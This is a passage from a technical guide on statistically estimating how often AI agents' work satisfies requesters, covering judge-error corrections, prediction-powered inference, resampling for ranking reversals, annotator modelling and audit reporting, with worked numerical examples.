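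This correction fails if error rates measured on one set of runs don't hold for another. Suppose the evaluators label only A's runs and use A's rates for both agents. B's corrected score is then (0.66 + 0.56 − 1)/(0.94 + 0.56 − 1) = 44%, although requesters would accept 58% of its work. A's false lead grows from four points to eight. As long as s + c is above 1, using the same rates for every agent widens the differences between scores but keeps their order, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking.

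Ameur and colleagues give the size of the error. If evaluators use the rates s₀ and c₀ for an agent whose rates are really s and c, the corrected score settles at a value that is off by

[p(s − s₀) + (1 − p)(c₀ − c)]/(s₀ + c₀ − 1)

For B this is −14 points. In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues applied the correction using the judge's exact average error rates. The corrected scores were still off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates from a random audit of each agent were off by less than 0.3 points on average.

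Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined real data in which two language models answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and two other models judged the answers. For one judge, s + c − 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, and for the other judge it was 0.18 and 0.53. A correction that used the same rates for both answering models gave a confidently negative difference between them when the true difference was positive.

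Fiedler recommends measuring s + c − 1 separately for each model and checking whether the difference is small relative to its uncertainty. This is a sensible warning sign, but Fiedler notes that passing the test doesn't prove that sharing rates is safe. The two agents above have values of 0.50 and 0.60, and the 95% interval for the difference, about −0.02 to 0.21, includes zero, yet sharing A's rates puts the agents in the wrong order. Even agents with identical values of s + c − 1 can have very different scores. If two agents both satisfy requesters half the time, one with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7 scores 60%, and one with s = 0.7 and c = 0.9 scores 40%.

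The correction is also unstable when s + c is close to 1, because it divides by s + c − 1, and it is undefined when s + c is exactly 1. At Fiedler's lowest value for that divisor, 0.09, a one-point change in the success score moves the corrected rate by about 11 points. The corrected rate is negative when the success score is below 1 − c. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, sets negative results to zero. A negative result can be due to chance in a small sample, or to error rates that were measured on a different kind of work.

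Evaluators can try to improve a shared correction by measuring error rates separately for short and long runs, easy and hard tasks, and so on, but when requesters are available, labelling a sample of each agent's work is simpler and safer. Ameur and colleagues tried separate error rates with 48 categories. With 600 labels, only 21% of the runs to be corrected fell into categories with enough labels to use, and even 4,800 labels covered only 80%. The average error fell from 18.8 to 7.7 points, while a random audit of 12% of the runs kept it at about 2.

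### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with a cheap prediction for every run. The grader's verdict can serve as the prediction, as can a model trained to guess what requesters will say. The estimate is

p = mean label + λ × (mean prediction on unlabelled runs − mean prediction on labelled runs)

The term in brackets corrects for a labelled sample that happens to look better or worse than the rest. With λ = 0, the predictions have no effect. Statisticians choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

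For example, suppose the evaluators draw 300 of A's runs without sorting them first, and by chance get 220 passes and 80 failures. Requesters accept 154 of the passes and 8 of the failures, or 54% of the sample. But the grader passed 73.3% of these runs and only 69.4% of the other 1,700, so the sample is a little too favourable. With the best λ, 0.51, the estimate is 0.54 + 0.51 × (0.694 − 0.733) = 0.52.

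A bad predictor doesn't bias this estimate, because the labels correct its mistakes, but it doesn't narrow the interval much either. If r is the correlation between predictions and labels, and there are far more unlabelled runs than labelled ones, the interval is about √(1 − r²) times as wide as it would be from the labels alone. For A's grader, r is 0.55, and adding 1,700 unlabelled runs makes the interval about 14% narrower.

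PULSE, the study of OpenHands users, applied the method to star ratings. Chen and colleagues report that intervals were 39.5% narrower on average across four comparisons, with reductions ranging from 5.5% to 65%. In the comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, the interval narrowed from [−4.0%, 11.8%] to [2.0%, 8.1%], which made the difference statistically significant.

Those reductions look too large. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and their correlation with users' ratings was only 0.29. The formula gives a reduction of about 4% for that correlation, and a 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. When Chen and colleagues used logistic regression, with a correlation of 0.24, the intervals were 3% to 6% narrower, close to what the formula predicts. The forest's larger reductions may have arisen because it was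 trained on some of the same ratings that were later used in the estimate. Forests fit their training data closely, so the predictions would seem far more accurate than they are on new sessions. Ameur and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting each run's label with a model that was not trained on that label.

The method also assumes that labelled and unlabelled runs come from the same distribution, which a random audit ensures but voluntary ratings don't. If satisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, the bracketed term removes only the part of the bias that the predictions account for.

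Runs can have unequal chances of being selected for labelling, as long as the evaluators know those chances. In Ameur and colleagues' version, every run contributes its prediction. A labelled run also contributes the difference between its label and its prediction, divided by its probability of selection. A's weights of seven and six are examples of this division. Evaluators can therefore sample heavily where the grader is least reliable, but every run must have some chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rankings. With a good judge, evaluators need fewer human verdicts, but they still need some.

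### The chance that two agents swap places

An interval for the difference allows for the choice of runs. The order could also change with different tasks or, where assessors stand in for requesters, with different assessors. Evaluators can estimate the combined effect by resampling the data they already have:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep both agents' runs and labels for each task together.
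2. Draw the assessors with replacement in the same way, and use only the verdicts of those drawn.
3. Recalculate both agents' intent satisfaction.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the order differs from the original one.

Drawing whole assessors matters because one strict assessor may have judged a hundred runs. The second step is unnecessary when the verdicts come from requesters, because each requester judges only their own request.

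Counting only the uncertainty in the sampled runs, A would come out ahead of B in about 4% of repeats of the study, reversing the order. If a new set of assessors would also change the difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of three points, the chance of a reversal rises to about 10%. These figures leave out any bias that every repeat would share.

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* describes a similar exercise with the TREC-4 systems, in which both the topics and the simulated assessors varied. About a tenth of system pairs gained or lost a statistically significant difference, and the choice of topics generally mattered more than the choice of assessor. The simulation needed little extra judging, because models of disagreement built from 20 accepted and 20 rejected documents per topic predicted the scores almost as well as models built from all the second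 judgments.

Tasks often come in groups, such as several issues from one code repository, and the resampling should then draw whole groups. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 40 repositories with ten tasks each. Treating the 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between agents in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% when the test compared whole repositories.

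Two further checks are useful on a larger leaderboard. Otero and colleagues compare two sets of judgments by listing which significant differences remain, disappear or reverse between them. Here, A's significant lead on scores disappears when the agents are compared on intent satisfaction, and B does not gain one. Ameur and colleagues suggest giving each agent every rank that the evidence allows. These ranks run from one more than the number of agents that are significantly better to the total number of agents minus those that are significantly worse. On intent satisfaction, A and B would both be ranked "first or second".

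### Modelling the assessors

When several annotators have judged each run, a majority vote treats them all as equally reliable. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each annotator's habits by comparing their verdicts with everyone else's. Its model assigns each run a hidden true quality and each annotator a table of probabilities for how often they give each grade to runs of each quality. It alternates between estimating the qualities from the tables and the tables from the qualities until the estimates settle. Each run then earns its expected credit, which can be a fraction.

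For example, suppose two lenient annotators accept a run and a careful one rejects it. The lenient pair accept 95% of good work and 50% of bad work, and the careful one accepts 90% and 10%. If half of all work is good, the probability that this run is good is

(0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10)/(0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.29

A majority vote would give it full credit, whereas STABLEVAL gives it 0.29.

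Bonagiri and colleagues wanted rankings that change little when some annotators drop out, and they compared STABLEVAL with majority vote. On MT-Bench, where 65 people judged six models and were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, the standard deviation of a model's rank was 0.20 under STABLEVAL and 0.26 under majority vote. Both methods ranked the models in the same order on the full data. On two data sets with more agreement, both methods were perfectly stable. On a small medical data set with two annotators and 39 responses, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote, with a standard deviation of 0.59 compared to 0.50.

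An audit of agents will often resemble the medical data more than MT-Bench, because most evaluators can collect only two or three verdicts per run. In simulations by Bonagiri and colleagues, STABLEVAL's scores were less accurate than majority vote's with three labels per item, and more accurate with five or more. Stability is also a limited goal, since a stable ranking can still be wrong.

The assumption of one true quality is a bigger problem for ambiguous requests. Suppose four assessors take "last year" to mean the calendar year, but the requester meant the financial year. If the model includes all five verdicts, it will rate the requester as unreliable and give their verdict less weight. STABLEVAL is therefore better suited to identifying strict or careless assessors in a group of secondary assessors who have all read the requester's note. The requester's verdict should stay outside the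 model and serve as the standard.

Using several LLM judges in place of people has the same weakness. In principle, the pattern of agreement among three judges can reveal their error rates without human labels if they make mistakes independently. Ameur and colleagues simulated judges with shared mistakes and found that the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' mistakes became more dependent. A random human audit of 10% of runs kept the error below one point. If all three judges prefer the same wrong reading of a request, they will appear accurate.

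### What to report and when to repeat the check

Evaluators should publish each agent's success score next to its intent satisfaction, with the interval and counts behind the latter. Readers also need to know whose intent counted, where the requests came from, how many requesters didn't answer, and which versions of the agent and grader were used. When comparing agents, evaluators should add the interval for the difference and the chance that the agents would swap places. For A and B, they could write that requesters would accept about 52% of A's work and 58% of B's, and that the true difference could plausibly be anything from a one-point lead for A to a 13-point lead for B.

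A ranking can leave some pairs of agents unordered. When Bodhwani and colleagues did not rank pairs whose difference was within the noise, the share of wrong orderings among the pairs they still ranked fell from 31% to 14.8%.

A measured gap applies to the agents, tasks and grader version used to measure it. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026), a study of rules for judging web agents, warns that its results may change with new tasks, interfaces or judge versions. Bodhwani and colleagues likewise advise repeating the audit when, for example, the judge or the set of candidates changes, rather than on fixed dates. A new agent therefore needs its own labels, as does an old one that its developers have since tuned against the grader.

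Correcting a judge with old labels is a poor substitute for collecting new ones. Bodhwani and colleagues tried to correct their judge by reweighting the simulated customers to match human ratings. This raised the judge's rank correlation with the benchmark's reward from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the correction, but the correlation was only 0.68 on held-out customer types.

A small audit between full audits can catch large changes. If requesters check 50 new passes from A and accept only half, the drop from 70% is about 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. A drop to 60% would usually go undetected in a sample that small, so failing to detect a change doesn't rule out a small one.
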